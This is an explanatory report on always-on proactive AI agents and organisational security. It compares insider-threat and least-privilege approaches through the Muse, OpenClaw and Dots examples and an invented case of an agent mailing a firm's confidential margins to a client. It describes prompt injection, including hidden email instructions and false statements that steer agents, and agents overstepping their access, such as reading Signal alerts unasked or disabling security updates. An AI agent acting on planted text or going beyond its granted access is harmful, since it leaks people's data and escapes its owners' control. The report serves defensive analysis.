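# AI agents that act without being asked: what they change in organisational security

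## What proactive agents are and how they come to act without being asked

A proactive agent is an AI assistant that decides what its user needs done and does it without being asked. It runs continuously and reads its user's mail, messages and files to work out what the user probably wants. In early 2026 such agents were becoming popular with developers and IT workers. By December Meta's agent had passed 10 million downloads, and OpenAI was switching its own on by default for companies with a ChatGPT Enterprise plan. An organisation can now acquire an agent without choosing to, through an employee's phone or an existing contract.

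In the autumn of 2026, Meta's agent, Muse, which a Meta employee had on her personal phone, reminded her to answer a message from her sister. The message was on Signal, an end-to-end encrypted messaging service, and as far as she knew, Muse could not see it. "I definitely did not grant it access to other apps," she wrote in an internal post that Reuters quoted in *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026).

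A colleague had traced the access to Muse's default set-up on Android phones, which included permission to read push notifications, the short alerts that apps put on the screen. Signal encrypts messages on their way between phones, but once a phone displays the text in an alert, any app with that permission can read it. Reuters then worked with staff at Signal and at the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society, to reproduce the access. Muse read Signal messages from the alerts on an Android phone and through the accessibility and screenshot tools on an Apple laptop. The testers had asked Muse to read the messages, so they confirmed that it could, but the evidence that it did so unasked is the employee's own post. Meta's spokesperson called the cases that Reuters had collected "isolated incidents" and said Muse reaches other apps only through permissions that people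 explicitly grant.

The agent acted without anyone having attacked the phone. It came across an unanswered message through a permission it held and sent a reminder that another user might well have welcomed.

### Four kinds of software

To tell whether a program is a proactive agent, it helps to ask what starts it and, separately, where its goal comes from. Running unattended does not make it proactive, because plenty of other software does that too.

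| Kind of software | What starts it | Where the goal comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool that answers a request | A person's request | The person, each time | A chatbot summarises an email on request |
| Automation | A schedule or an event | A person, in advance, as a fixed rule | A mail filter files every invoice |
| Agent with a stated goal | A request, or a schedule or event that a person set up | A person; the agent picks the steps | An agent buys the ingredients for a breakfast it was told to plan |
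| Proactive agent | A schedule or an event | The agent infers it from what it reads | An assistant adds soap to a shopping list after reading a text message |

*Introducing ChatGPT agent* (OpenAI, 2025) includes a sample request to plan and buy the ingredients for a Japanese breakfast for four. The user sets the goal, and the agent finds the recipes and the shops. OpenAI described the product as "proactively choosing from a toolbox of agentic skills", but the agent chose only how to carry out a task it had been given. This report uses "proactive" more strictly, for agents that act without being asked. Isa Fulford, who worked on the product, drew this distinction in a Sequoia Capital interview about the launch, *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*. She said that the user started every agent task at that point, but that in future the agent should also do things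 "without you having to even ask in the first place".

Routines, a feature of Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code, are harder to classify. According to Anthropic's *Automate work with routines*, a routine is a saved prompt, with the code and connected services it needs, that runs on a schedule, when another program calls it, or when something happens on the code-hosting site GitHub. It keeps running when the owner's laptop is closed. But because a person wrote down its purpose, it is an agent with a stated goal, whenever it runs.

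*Proactive Agent Research Environment* (Nathani, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulated phone for testing assistants. In one example, a user has a half-finished shopping list, and her roommate texts that they are out of soap. A proactive assistant adds soap to the list, while a reactive one does nothing until she asks. In what follows, "reactive tool" means software that acts only when a person gives it an instruction, such as a chatbot.

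Nathani and colleagues also give the relationship a formal definition. The user has a set of goals that she has not stated. At each step she acts first. The agent then takes in what she did, what it has itself seen and done so far, and any outside events such as an incoming email, and from these it produces a plan, which is a list of actions. At most steps the plan is empty. When it is not, the agent proposes it, and the user accepts if she believes it will help with one of her goals. Only then does the agent carry it out. Two numbers measure how well the arrangement works:

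acceptance rate = plans the user accepts ÷ plans the agent proposes

success rate = the user's goals achieved by the end ÷ all the user's goals

A proactive agent has to raise both its acceptance rate and the share of the user's goals it meets, but improving one tends to lower the other. If it makes only one proposal a week, about something certain, its acceptance rate will be perfect but nearly all the goals will go unmet. Proposing everything it can think of will catch more of the goals, but the user will have to spend much of her time rejecting proposals. A reactive tool never faces this trade-off because the user gives it the goal in her request.

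### One cycle of OpenClaw, step by step

A language model produces nothing until a program sends it text. An agent that acts without being asked is therefore a language model plus a program that keeps sending it text. Most of the agent's apparent initiative depends on when the program sends text and what that text contains.

OpenClaw is the best example for studying how agents come to act without being asked. It is an open-source agent released in November 2025 and formerly called ClawdBot, then Moltbot. It runs on the user's own computer and, according to Krebs on Security (2026), takes the initiative "based on what it knows about your life". Its developers publish its documentation, and successive copies from 2026 record the default messages and rules in far more detail than commercial makers' launch pages do.

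The cycle begins with a trigger, the event or schedule that starts the agent working. OpenClaw's main trigger is the heartbeat, a fixed message that the program sends to the model every 30 minutes unless the user changes the interval. If the agent is already busy, the heartbeat waits. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat (Gateway)* (2026) specifies that this message goes where the user's words would normally go, and the model answers it as it would answer a person. The October 2026 copy of OpenClaw's *Automation* also lists jobs at exact times, messages from outside services, and new email, which OpenClaw passes to a separate session after checking the sender.

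Next the agent reads its workspace. By default a heartbeat runs in the main session, so the model's input includes the user's recent conversation. The wake-up message tells the agent to read HEARTBEAT.md, a short checklist that the user keeps. The sample checklist includes "Quick scan: anything urgent in inboxes?", which requires the agent to open the inboxes. OpenClaw also loads any "standing orders" into every session. These written instructions give the agent permanent authority over a defined area of work. By the end of this step, the model's input contains both the user's instructions and strangers' emails.

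The next part of the cycle is the inferred goal, which is what the agent concludes from evidence that its user wants, rather than what the user has said. OpenClaw's developers changed their minds about this part more than any other. In the 7 January copy of OpenClaw's *Heartbeat (Gateway)* (2026), the default message was a very open-ended instruction to "Consider outstanding tasks" and to check up on "your human" now and then during the day. By 16 January, it had become an instruction to follow the checklist strictly, with the added line "Do not infer or repeat old tasks from prior chats", although the explanation underneath still described the older wording.

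In the spring, OpenClaw brought inference back as a separate feature. The May copy of OpenClaw's *Automation* describes "inferred commitments", follow-ups that the agent draws from ordinary conversation. If a user mentioned an interview tomorrow, OpenClaw might ask afterwards how it went; if she said she was exhausted, it might ask later whether she had slept. OpenClaw looked for these openings in an extra pass over the recent exchange, which it kept out of the visible conversation. The feature was off by default, and OpenClaw's published sample settings capped it at three follow-ups a day. In version 2026.8.1, the developers removed the feature and deleted the stored follow-ups. Users now have to set up any reminders explicitly, and OpenClaw warns that these "do not restore inferred follow-ups".

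So the agent best known for acting unprompted has, on paper, moved partway back towards stated goals. "Anything urgent in inboxes?" is an instruction, but the agent still has to work out what counts as urgent for this person on this day, and what she would like done about it. The difference between stated and inferred goals is one of degree, and a vague checklist leaves the agent to infer most of what the user wants.

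The agent must then decide whether to act. In OpenClaw, if the model decides that nothing needs attention, it replies with a code phrase, and the program discards the reply as long as no more than 300 characters accompany the phrase. The user's phone stays silent whether the agent found nothing or misjudged something important. As of May, heartbeats also never created a task record, while scheduled jobs always did. By October, the developers had moved heartbeats onto the common scheduler, which keeps a history of its runs.

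The assistant that Nathani and colleagues built makes this decision more cautiously. While it observes, it has only read-only tools and can either wait or send the user a proposal. It gets tools that can change things only after the user accepts. OpenClaw's documentation describes the heartbeat as a full agent turn with no such division, so whether the agent stops at an alert or goes on to act depends on its instructions and on what its user has connected. Nathani and colleagues trace the underlying problem, which is much older than language models, to Eric Horvitz. In his principles for shared control between people and software, Horvitz argued that an intervention should depend on how confident the system is and how much harm a mistake would do. A user can quickly delete an unwanted bar of soap from a list but cannot recall an unwanted email to a client.

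An agent acts through the accounts connected to it. OpenClaw can manage an inbox and a calendar, run programs, browse the web, and send messages through Discord, Signal, Teams or WhatsApp. According to Krebs on Security, it is most useful when it has complete access to its user's digital life. That same access creates the security problem. The agent also works faster and sees more than its user. On the simulated phone, the user has to open the messaging app and find the conversation before writing, while the assistant can call any function in any app directly. The assistant also receives the full text of a new email, not just the shortened alert the user gets.

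Last, the agent stores information for next time. OpenClaw keeps lasting facts in a file named MEMORY.md. The checklist can also change. The user can ask the agent to rewrite it, or add a standing line to the wake-up message telling the agent to replace the checklist when it is out of date. With that line in place, the agent writes part of the instructions for its own next run. This is convenient, but it means that one bad inference, or one sentence from a stranger's email, can persist into later runs.

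The cycle repeats every half hour, up to 48 times a day. Each round costs money because the model has to process the whole context, and OpenClaw suggests that users consider a cheaper model for heartbeats. Users who do so rely on a weaker model to decide what deserves action than to answer their questions.

### What came to market in 2026

The large companies followed in the second half of the year, mostly running the agent on their own computers instead of the user's.

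Muse came out in September. Meta runs each user's copy on a dedicated virtual machine, an emulated computer in the company's cloud that also holds the user's data and logins. When a user shares a goal with Muse, it keeps working after she closes the app and comes back when something changes or when it needs approval. It can also work from memory, making suggestions unprompted and acting on details that the user "only mentioned once". Meta gives the example of turning a recipe video saved on Instagram into a grocery list.

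OpenAI released Dots on 29 September, and its *Introducing dots* describes them as "always-on agents built to handle everything". Each has its own cloud computer and at launch ran on the GPT-6 Astra model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). At first only Pro subscribers could have one. Sam Altman, the chief executive, told Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, that the feature needs a lot of computing power and that a small release would help OpenAI learn how people use it. On 2 December the company extended it to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide. OpenAI's announcement, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, gives an example of an agent inferring a goal. Without being asked to watch the price, the agent notices that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, looks up the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund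 request once she approves. Dots are also available on OpenAI's two business plans, and enterprise customers have them unless an administrator turns them off.

xAI's Grok Bot is closer to the agent with a stated goal. *Grok Bot for Enterprise* (xAI, 2026) describes a Bot as a worker that someone creates for one job and that runs around the clock on its own cloud computer. The user can show it a routine once, and it then runs the routine by itself. Some advertised uses leave more for the Bot to infer, such as a procurement Bot that watches what a company spends on its suppliers and finds places to cut. When the enterprise version launched in September, xAI let existing customers invite their whole organisation free for two weeks, including people without a paid seat. Google and Microsoft also have always-on agents, and OpenAI is bringing "specialist" Dots into Agent 365, Microsoft's system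 for managing agents.

Where an agent runs matters less than the makers suggest on their pages. OpenClaw runs on its user's own machine and can reach anything there unless the user restricts its access. Running an agent on a separate cloud computer removes that exposure and keeps different customers' agents apart, but it doesn't limit what the agent can do through the accounts and devices its user has linked to it. Muse was running on such a machine when it read the Signal message, which it could do because the phone was forwarding alerts to it.

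### The security terms

A credential, such as a password or a secret key, proves to a system who is asking. An access token is a credential that a service issues to a program, usually after the user signs in, so that the program can use the account without the password. Agents collect credentials, including access tokens. Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security firm DVULN, found hundreds of OpenClaw control pages open to the internet. In a post on Twitter/X, which Krebs on Security reported, he warned that a visitor to a misconfigured page could read every credential the agent used.

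A permission lets a particular account or program do a particular thing. Muse users, for instance, choose whether the agent may only read their mail or may also send it. Least privilege is the rule that a person or program gets only the access its task requires. The rule is sound but hard to apply to a proactive agent, because nobody can list the access a task requires before the agent has chosen the task.

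An audit log is the record of who did what in a system, which investigators consult after an incident. Prompt injection is text placed in material an agent reads, which the agent wrongly follows as an instruction. It works because a language model receives its user's orders and the body of an email as the same kind of input and cannot reliably tell them apart. A hostile email can do no harm in a chatbot until a person pastes it in, but a proactive agent opens the email on its own. An insider threat is the risk that someone with legitimate access harms the organisation, on purpose or not.

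People disagree about whether the "someone" in that definition can be a piece of software. Some see the agent as an insider that has legitimate access and uses judgement, and think an organisation should manage it much as it manages an employee. Others see it as a program with too much authority and would take some of that authority away. People who agree on what the agent is can still disagree about whether to admit such agents at all. O'Reilly regards that question as settled, arguing that the economics make wide adoption inevitable "regardless of the security tradeoffs involved". But Paul reports that some banks and retailers have started blocking agents.

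## The view that an agent should be managed like an employee with inside access

Organisations give people access that they could misuse, and have spent decades developing checks, records and procedures to manage that risk. One response to proactive agents is to extend those arrangements to software. Its best-known advocate is Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft. In June 2026 he said that businesses would have to give agents identities, policies and sandboxes (closed-off spaces to run in), according to Windows Report's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Says AI Agents Should Be Managed Like Employees*. He published his reasoning in an essay that October. By then security companies had been making similar arguments for about a year.

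### The argument for treating agents as insiders

Nadella (2026), in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, argues that companies should treat AI models as insider risks because any capable actor with access to important systems "can make mistakes or be compromised". This does not assume that models are malicious. Engineers could trace a fault in ordinary software to a particular piece of code, but they cannot trace a language model's output to particular training data or to particular weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Companies nonetheless give models their most sensitive data and let them take important actions. The customer remains responsible for those actions whatever the supplier promises, and so has to plan for the model to fail. Companies already know how to manage insiders by establishing who someone is, limiting what that person can do, and logging what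 they do.

Nadella proposes strict controls that sit outside the model, following a principle from the 1970s that a program must not be able to bypass or alter whatever enforces its permissions. No model would check its own work, and every meaningful action would leave a tamper-proof record that people can read. The company would assume from the start that the model is compromised, and an authorised person could stop it in the middle of a task. Nadella also posted the essay on X, where Elon Musk and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI responded, as Constantin reported in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (2026) for The Next Web.

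In Sydney in November, Nadella told an audience of bank customers and staff that each agent needs its own identity, permissions and audit trail, as an employee does. Neely (2026), in *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, argues that ability and authority are separate questions, so a brilliant analyst does not get signing rights over the company's treasury account just for being brilliant. Neely thinks most companies decide both questions with a single click when they deploy an AI system.

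Wendi Whitmore, chief security intelligence officer at the security company Palo Alto Networks, puts more weight on attackers. "Insider threats can take the form of a rogue AI agent", she writes in her introduction to the company's *6 Predictions for the AI Economy*, a set of forecasts for 2026. The forecasts describe an agent as "a tireless digital employee" that is always on, that other systems trust, and that may have far too much access if it is badly configured. Attackers will therefore prefer agents to people as targets. One well-made prompt injection would give them "an autonomous insider at their command", able to delete backups or copy out the customer database. Whitmore adds that machines and agents already outnumber human employees by 82 to 1, but elsewhere the document gives that ratio for "machine identities", a term that also covers the accounts of ordinary software.

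Steve Wilson, the chief AI and product officer of the security company Exabeam, makes this case in an interview, Computer Weekly's *Exabeam*. He says that someone with valid credentials can get past a firewall, but software can still detect that the person is not behaving as they did yesterday. Exabeam has long monitored people and devices such as laptops and servers this way. Wilson wants to add agents as a third class, "non-human intelligent entities", and to treat them "less like traditional software and more like insider threats". He describes emails with hidden instructions for Microsoft's Copilot assistant to zip up a user's files and send them out, and says that similar attacks on Slack's bots are much the same as tricking a human insider. Part of his case also rests on separate evidence from Anthropic's tests of whether models choose harmful actions themselves.

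One version of the argument concerns shadow agents, which employees connect to work accounts without the organisation's approval. Borah (2026), in *Shadow AI Agents*, points out that such an agent inherits whatever permissions the employee has, often more than the employee realises, and acts on them without a second approval. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has published the article on its site, but Akto, which sells agent security and employs Borah, published it first.

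Most of the people making this case sell products that put it into practice. Customers often use Exabeam's analytics to detect insider threats, and Wilson recommends analysing agents' behaviour. Palo Alto Networks predicts that companies will need an "AI firewall" and sells products to protect AI systems. Microsoft sells both insider-risk software and Agent 365. Mrityunjay Gautam, the head of security at the grocery-delivery company Instacart, buys such products, and he too wants companies to treat agents as "thinking entities" that could become the ultimate insider threat. However, he said so in Rasmussen's *AI agents are the new insider threat* (2026), an interview that the identity company Okta published. These commercial interests don't make the argument wrong, but Nadella, Wilson and Borah all argue by analogy, and none of them gives a figure for how much harm the approach prevents.

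The analogy is most persuasive for actions that an agent is allowed to take. A permission check determines whether an account may open a file or send an email. An employee who leaks a document is usually allowed to do both, so every check passes. Insider programmes exist to judge whether opening and sending that document made sense for that person on that day. A proactive agent creates the same problem more often because it chooses its own tasks. Rex Booth, head of security at the identity company SailPoint, says in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) that when someone or something uses legitimate credentials, "it's incredibly difficult to decipher" whether the cause is malice, a mistake or a hijacked account.

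### Who counts as an insider

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defines an insider as "any person who has or had authorized access to or knowledge of" an organisation's resources. Its *Defining Insider Threats* describes the threat as the insider using that access to do harm, "wittingly or unwittingly". The CERT programme at Carnegie Mellon University, which has studied insiders since 2001, uses a similar definition. The seventh edition of its *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) refers to an individual who could use authorised access "either maliciously or unintentionally" in a way that harms the organisation.

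Both definitions therefore include unintended harm, and both concern human beings. CERT's guide also draws its evidence from human conduct. In each of its more than 3,000 incidents, a court convicted someone or found someone liable, so an agent could appear only as a tool that a person used.

CISA distinguishes intentional, or malicious, insider threats from unintentional ones, which it divides into negligent and accidental. It has no separate type for insiders tricked by outsiders, and counts opening an infected attachment in a phishing email as an accident. Many practitioners do treat tricked insiders as a separate type. Morey Haber, an adviser at the security company BeyondTrust, sorts incidents into malicious, negligent and compromised, as SecureWorld reports, and SANS Institute's *What Is Your Definition of Insider Threat* calls the tricked insider a "victim".

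| Category | Intent | Knowledge of the rules | Who answers for the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | The insider wants to harm the organisation or to gain at its expense | Usually knows the rules and breaks them | The insider, through dismissal or the courts |
| Negligent | The insider wants no harm but chooses to take a risk | Knows the rules and ignores them | The insider, through discipline or training |
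| Accidental | None | May know the rules well and slip anyway | The organisation, which expects some accidents and limits the damage |
| Compromised | An outsider's | Does not realise that a rule is being broken | The outsider; the organisation treats the insider as a victim |

Real cases are less clear-cut than the table. Gardner and colleagues describe employees who took their own work to a new job, not knowing that their old employer owned it, and were astonished when the police arrested them. Carl Windsor, head of security at Fortinet, thinks most insider data loss comes from routine carelessness, such as emailing a sensitive file to the wrong address.

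CISA has not extended these categories to agents, and its advice on misbehaving agents is separate from its advice on insiders. It revised its main insider guide on 9 September 2026, but the new material on AI covers only the use of AI to manipulate or deceive, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reports that in October CISA, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency jointly listed ten voluntary practices for incidents involving "rogue AI agents".

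### One unrequested email under each category

An invented case shows how well the categories fit. Dana manages clients at a consultancy, and her proactive agent can read her mail, search the company's files and send messages from her account. On Monday a client writes that he is looking forward to seeing the numbers. A colleague of Dana's replies that they should be ready by Thursday. On Friday morning the agent reads the thread, sees that no one has sent the numbers, and infers that the client is waiting. It finds a spreadsheet with a suitable name and sends it with an apology for the delay. The spreadsheet contains the firm's confidential costs and profit margins. The client was waiting for a two-page summary that Dana meant to write that afternoon.

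An investigator who saw only the log might suspect a malicious insider, because it shows a search for a sensitive file and then an email sending that file outside the company. The steps were also deliberate, since each one served the goal of getting the numbers to the client. But the agent had no grievance, stood to gain nothing, and was trying to help Dana, so the category fits what it did but not why.

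Whether the agent was **negligent** depends on what it had been given to read. CISA describes a negligent insider as someone who knows the rules and chooses to ignore them. If the agent's standing instructions prohibited sending cost data outside the firm and it sent the spreadsheet anyway, that resembles negligence. But it may have broken the rule because it did not recognise the spreadsheet as cost data, and an investigator will struggle to distinguish that from choosing to ignore the rule. If the rule appeared only in a staff handbook that Dana once signed, the agent never received it and so could not have chosen to ignore it.

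**Accidental** is the closest fit. One of CISA's examples is an employee who mistypes an address and sends a sensitive document to a competitor, which has the same effect. But that employee made a mistake in carrying out a sensible plan, while the agent's plan was itself the mistake, so preventing it may take different measures. A warning that the recipient is outside the company might stop the employee, but the agent already had that information. People's slips are also scattered, whereas if all of Dana's colleagues use the same agent with the same settings, similar threads could lead to the same mistake across the firm.

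The term **compromised** does not fit this version, because nobody outside the firm did anything wrong. It would fit much better if the client's email also contained an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any AI assistant to attach the latest cost spreadsheet. That would be prompt injection, and the outsider would have intended the leak. The comparison with a tricked employee is still loose. Phishing usually deceives people about who is writing to them, and training can teach them to check, but the agent may have identified the sender correctly and followed the hidden text anyway.

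A more careful attacker would leave out the instruction and write only a false statement, such as "We still haven't received the cost model you promised." A filter looking for hidden commands would find none, but an agent that infers its goals from evidence might still act on the statement. For such an agent, being tricked differs little from being mistaken, because in both cases it drew a wrong conclusion from a thread. The difference is whether the person who wrote the thread was honest, and the log does not record that.

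The answer can also depend on who set the agent's permissions. Suppose company policy required Dana to approve every email that her agent sent outside the firm, and she switched that setting off because it annoyed her. She would then be a negligent insider, like someone who lets another person follow them through a secure door, which is one of CISA's examples. But suppose the agent's maker had left approval off by default and Dana never saw the setting, much as Muse's default set-up on Android included permission to read notifications. Blaming her would then make little sense. The nearest match in CISA's scheme is an indirect third-party threat, a flaw in a supplier's system that exposes the organisation's resources. Palo Alto Networks' *AI Agents as Both Third-Party Risk and Insider Threat* similarly argues that the line between inside and outside no longer holds for agents. If Dana was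 about to join the client, wanted it to have the margins, and left her agent loosely configured so that she could blame the software, the leak would be deliberate.

The email, the file and the recipient are much the same in all of these versions. Investigators try to establish what a person who sent such an email knew and wanted, but if an agent sent it, the useful questions are mostly about people: who wrote the text it acted on, who gave it permission to send, and who decided what rules it would see.

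### What insider programmes have to offer

Measures that restrict or record employees' access mostly work for agents too, though often for a different reason, while measures that rely on a person's fears, loyalties or reputation do not.

Screening begins before anyone has access. Gardner and colleagues recommend checking a candidate's criminal record, credentials and previous jobs, with closer checks for riskier positions and new checks when someone moves into one. Similarly, an agent can be given trial tasks before it gets real accounts, with harder trials for wider access. In one respect this is better than a reference from a former employer, because the firm can give the agent Dana's thread a thousand times and count how often it sends the wrong file. But the result goes out of date faster than a check on a new recruit, because the agent's maker can replace its model or instructions overnight.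 OpenClaw's default wake-up message, for example, went from open-ended to strict in nine days in January 2026. The firm therefore needs to repeat the trials after every substantial change.

Separation of duties means dividing a task so that nobody can complete it alone, as when a bank has two officials sign a large cheque. This works with people largely because a thief would have to find an accomplice. With agents, it works only if the ones handling each part fail in different ways. Two copies of one model may misread the same thread in the same way, or follow the same planted text, without colluding. This is why Nadella wants more than one model involved in important outcomes. Gardner and colleagues also warn that employees easily get round separation of duties when it is enforced only by a written policy and not by a technical control. That warning applies even more to software that may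 misapply the policy or never see it.

Offboarding, the withdrawal of access when someone leaves, applies to agents almost unchanged. In one of CERT's cases, a network administrator who alone held the passwords refused to hand them over, and his government employer lost access to its main network for nearly two weeks. An agent will not refuse out of revenge, but it can easily keep its access after it is no longer needed. It keeps a token for every service that someone connected to it, and if it runs in the cloud, it can continue working after its user has left the company. Offboarding an agent means revoking those tokens and deleting its stored memory. The firm can do this only if it knows the agent exists, and Borah argues that many firms have no inventory of their employees' agents.

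A behavioural baseline is a record of normal activity that makes unusual activity stand out. In another CERT case, after-hours network use exposed a customer-service contractor who was posting a customer's card details on the internet. An agent works at night by design, so after-hours activity is a weak sign of misuse, but the files it opens and the people it writes to may still be informative. If the agent works through Dana's account, its activity also distorts Dana's baseline.

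An agent is in some ways simpler to monitor than an employee. Gardner and colleagues tell organisations to take legal advice before they monitor staff, to leave messages to doctors and lawyers alone, and to avoid making people feel that "big brother" is watching. An agent has no privacy or morale of its own to protect, but the log of what it read will contain a lot of other people's mail.

Deterrence does not carry over from employees to agents. Employers brief staff on the rules and the consequences of breaking them, and have them sign an agreement every year. Putting the rules in an agent's instructions may well change what it does. Adding a threat of punishment may also change its output, as any added text might, but the employer cannot carry out the threat because the agent has no salary, career or liberty to lose.

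Disciplining an agent fails for the same reason. Withdrawing its access after a bad email is a repair, so nobody needs to ask whether it is proportionate. That question matters a great deal with employees, because people who feel unjustly treated sometimes retaliate, as Gardner and colleagues found. Organisations can therefore suspend an agent on a faint suspicion, which they are not free to do with staff, and they need to apologise only to its user.

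The most important thing insider programmes lose when applied to agents is motive, which they use to anticipate harm. CISA's *Managing Insider Threats* advises closer monitoring when a person of concern has the "interest, motive, and ability" to do harm. Managers are supposed to notice debts, sudden wealth and grudges. CERT describes a lead engineer at a government agency who learned that her employer planned to demote her and cut her pay. She wrote obscure code to hinder the handover, filed a grievance, resigned, and wiped the agency's only known copy of the source code for a safety-related system. Her managers had reasons to worry before she wiped the code. Dana's agent was equally helpful on Thursday and Friday, and people could have assessed only its ability to do harm, which depends heavily on the permissions they grant.

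### Whether the comparison needs an agent to have intentions

Calling Dana's agent an insider threat suggests that it betrayed someone, which it did not. Some of the view's supporters encourage that reading. Whitmore writes of "rogue" agents, and Microsoft's *Beware of double agents* (2025) uses the language of espionage while also recommending that companies treat AI "as a teammate, not a threat". Such language draws attention to the software's character, when whoever connected it to the shared files made the decisions that mattered. It also gives those people something else to blame.

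Supporters can reply that the word "insider" concerns access and effect. Haber, quoted in Security Magazine, defines an insider threat by legitimate access and includes AI agents that work with delegated privileges. *Categories of Insider Threats*, from the American trade body the Intelligence and National Security Alliance, has a category for insiders who cause harm "through action or inaction without malicious intent". *Why AI agents are a new insider threat for business* (Cox, 2025) goes further and says the danger lies in the absence of any intent. Cox, who runs Exabeam's sales in Asia and the Pacific, says an agent can expose sensitive data "simply by pursuing an inferred goal", which is a fair description of what happened to Dana.

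The reply justifies monitoring agents, but it doesn't justify applying the insider categories to them, because those depend on what the insider knew and wanted. An organisation can't distinguish negligence, accident and malice by access and effect alone when the same file reaches the same client in each case. The SANS Institute advises organisations to hunt malicious insiders and help all the others, perhaps with a different team for each job. That choice doesn't matter for Dana's agent, because someone has to change its permissions, instructions or model however the incident is classified.

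Nadella's version withstands the objection best because it doesn't depend on what a model wants, but it does so by dropping much of what managing an employee involves. Few employers assume that a new recruit is working for an attacker, and most trust recruits more as they prove reliable. Nadella says that the best system will be the one "that enables us to trust the model the least". A security engineer could apply Nadella's controls to any powerful program that might misbehave, without thinking of it as an employee.

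## The view that an agent is software with too much authority

Engineers usually restrict what a program can reach when they cannot trust it, and many would treat agents the same way, whether or not an agent resembles a colleague. They ask what is the worst that could happen with the agent's current access, then reduce that access until the organisation could tolerate that outcome. Proactive agents are obvious candidates for this treatment because they are most useful with wide access and hold it continuously.

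### Six agencies' case for ordinary security

The main official statement of this view is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026), which sets out the position of six government cyber agencies, two from the United States and the others from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The paper argues that AI systems are "fundamentally IT systems" because they run on software and hardware, operate over networks and connect to other digital services. It therefore advises organisations to secure agents within their existing frameworks instead of creating a separate discipline. Those frameworks already include least privilege, continuous monitoring and defence in depth (overlapping safeguards, so that no single failure leaves a system unprotected).

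The agencies sort the risks into five categories and illustrate each with invented examples.

| Risk category | What goes wrong | One of the agencies' examples |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than its work needs, or someone steals its identity | An attacker uses a procurement agent's access to approve payments |
| Design and configuration | The system checks access only at start-up, or nobody vets an outside component | A support agent keeps relying on old permissions after an attacker takes over its scheduling component |
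| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended, or an attacker steers it | An agent told to maximise uptime turns off security updates to avoid restarts |
| Structural | Faults spread between connected agents and tools | Linked agents accept one another's false outputs and pass them on |
| Accountability | Nobody can establish which component or decision caused an action | Several agents together approve a wrong payment, and scattered logs hide where the error began |

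In the agencies' procurement example, an organisation sets up an agent to approve purchases and write to suppliers. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at the start. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the procurement agent uses and gains all of that agent's access. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments without setting off an alert, and the audit log looks normal because the actions came from a trusted account.

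This agent could both edit contracts and approve payments, and no one had checked since the first day whether it needed to. That problem is clear without deciding whether the agent was malicious, negligent or a victim. The agencies recommend strict least privilege, a fresh check of authority at each request, and a separate identity for each agent. They also tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks.

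AI developers are less confident that the old frameworks are enough. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), published by their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, describes a class of security problems that existing frameworks "were not designed to address". The Forum's remedy is nonetheless similar, because it argues that the model fails in ways that are hard to predict, while conventional controls work well on an agent's tools and surroundings and can determine how far the damage spreads. The same hostile message may do little harm if the agent is confined to a few tools, but cause a data leak if it has broad access to files and stored passwords.

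### The confused deputy

The agencies call the procurement scenario an example of a "confused deputy", a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority on their behalf. The term comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes a "nearly true" incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers shared a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. A customer could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in a system directory, so the staff had given it permission to write anywhere in that directory, which also held the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The customer had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system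 let it overwrite the records.

Hardy could not blame any one line of code. The code that wrote the output had been correct until the staff gave the compiler its extra permission. After that, the compiler had authority from both the customer and the company, and no way to indicate which it was using for a particular file. Tymshare first added a command for switching between the two, but some of its programs needed more than two. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, a kind of key that both identifies one file and permits its use. Under that system, the customer would have had to give the compiler a key to the output file, and the customer had no key to the billing records.

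Both remedies need a program that can keep one party's requests apart from another's. Language models cannot do this reliably, which is why prompt injection works. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which people typed database commands into web forms. Developers can prevent that attack by fixing beforehand which part of a query is the command, so that the database treats everything else as data. David C points out that a model has no such division and only predicts the next piece of text. He therefore calls models "inherently confusable" deputies and doubts that anyone will ever fully prevent prompt injection. Designers should assume that an attacker could gain direct use of every tool the model controls. He suggests that if they cannot tolerate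 that risk, the task may not suit a language model.

The comparison has caught on. Krebs on Security quotes a security firm that applied Hardy's term to a 2026 attack on the coding assistant Cline.

David C also cites a rule from an exchange on X between two software developers, Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. Dana is the consultant whose agent sent a client the firm's confidential margins. The client has no right to search the firm's files, so under this rule the agent would have lost that ability when it read his email. The rule would have kept the margins inside the firm, even with an honest client and no attack. But the agent would also have been much less useful to Dana, because most of what it does for her begins with someone else's message.

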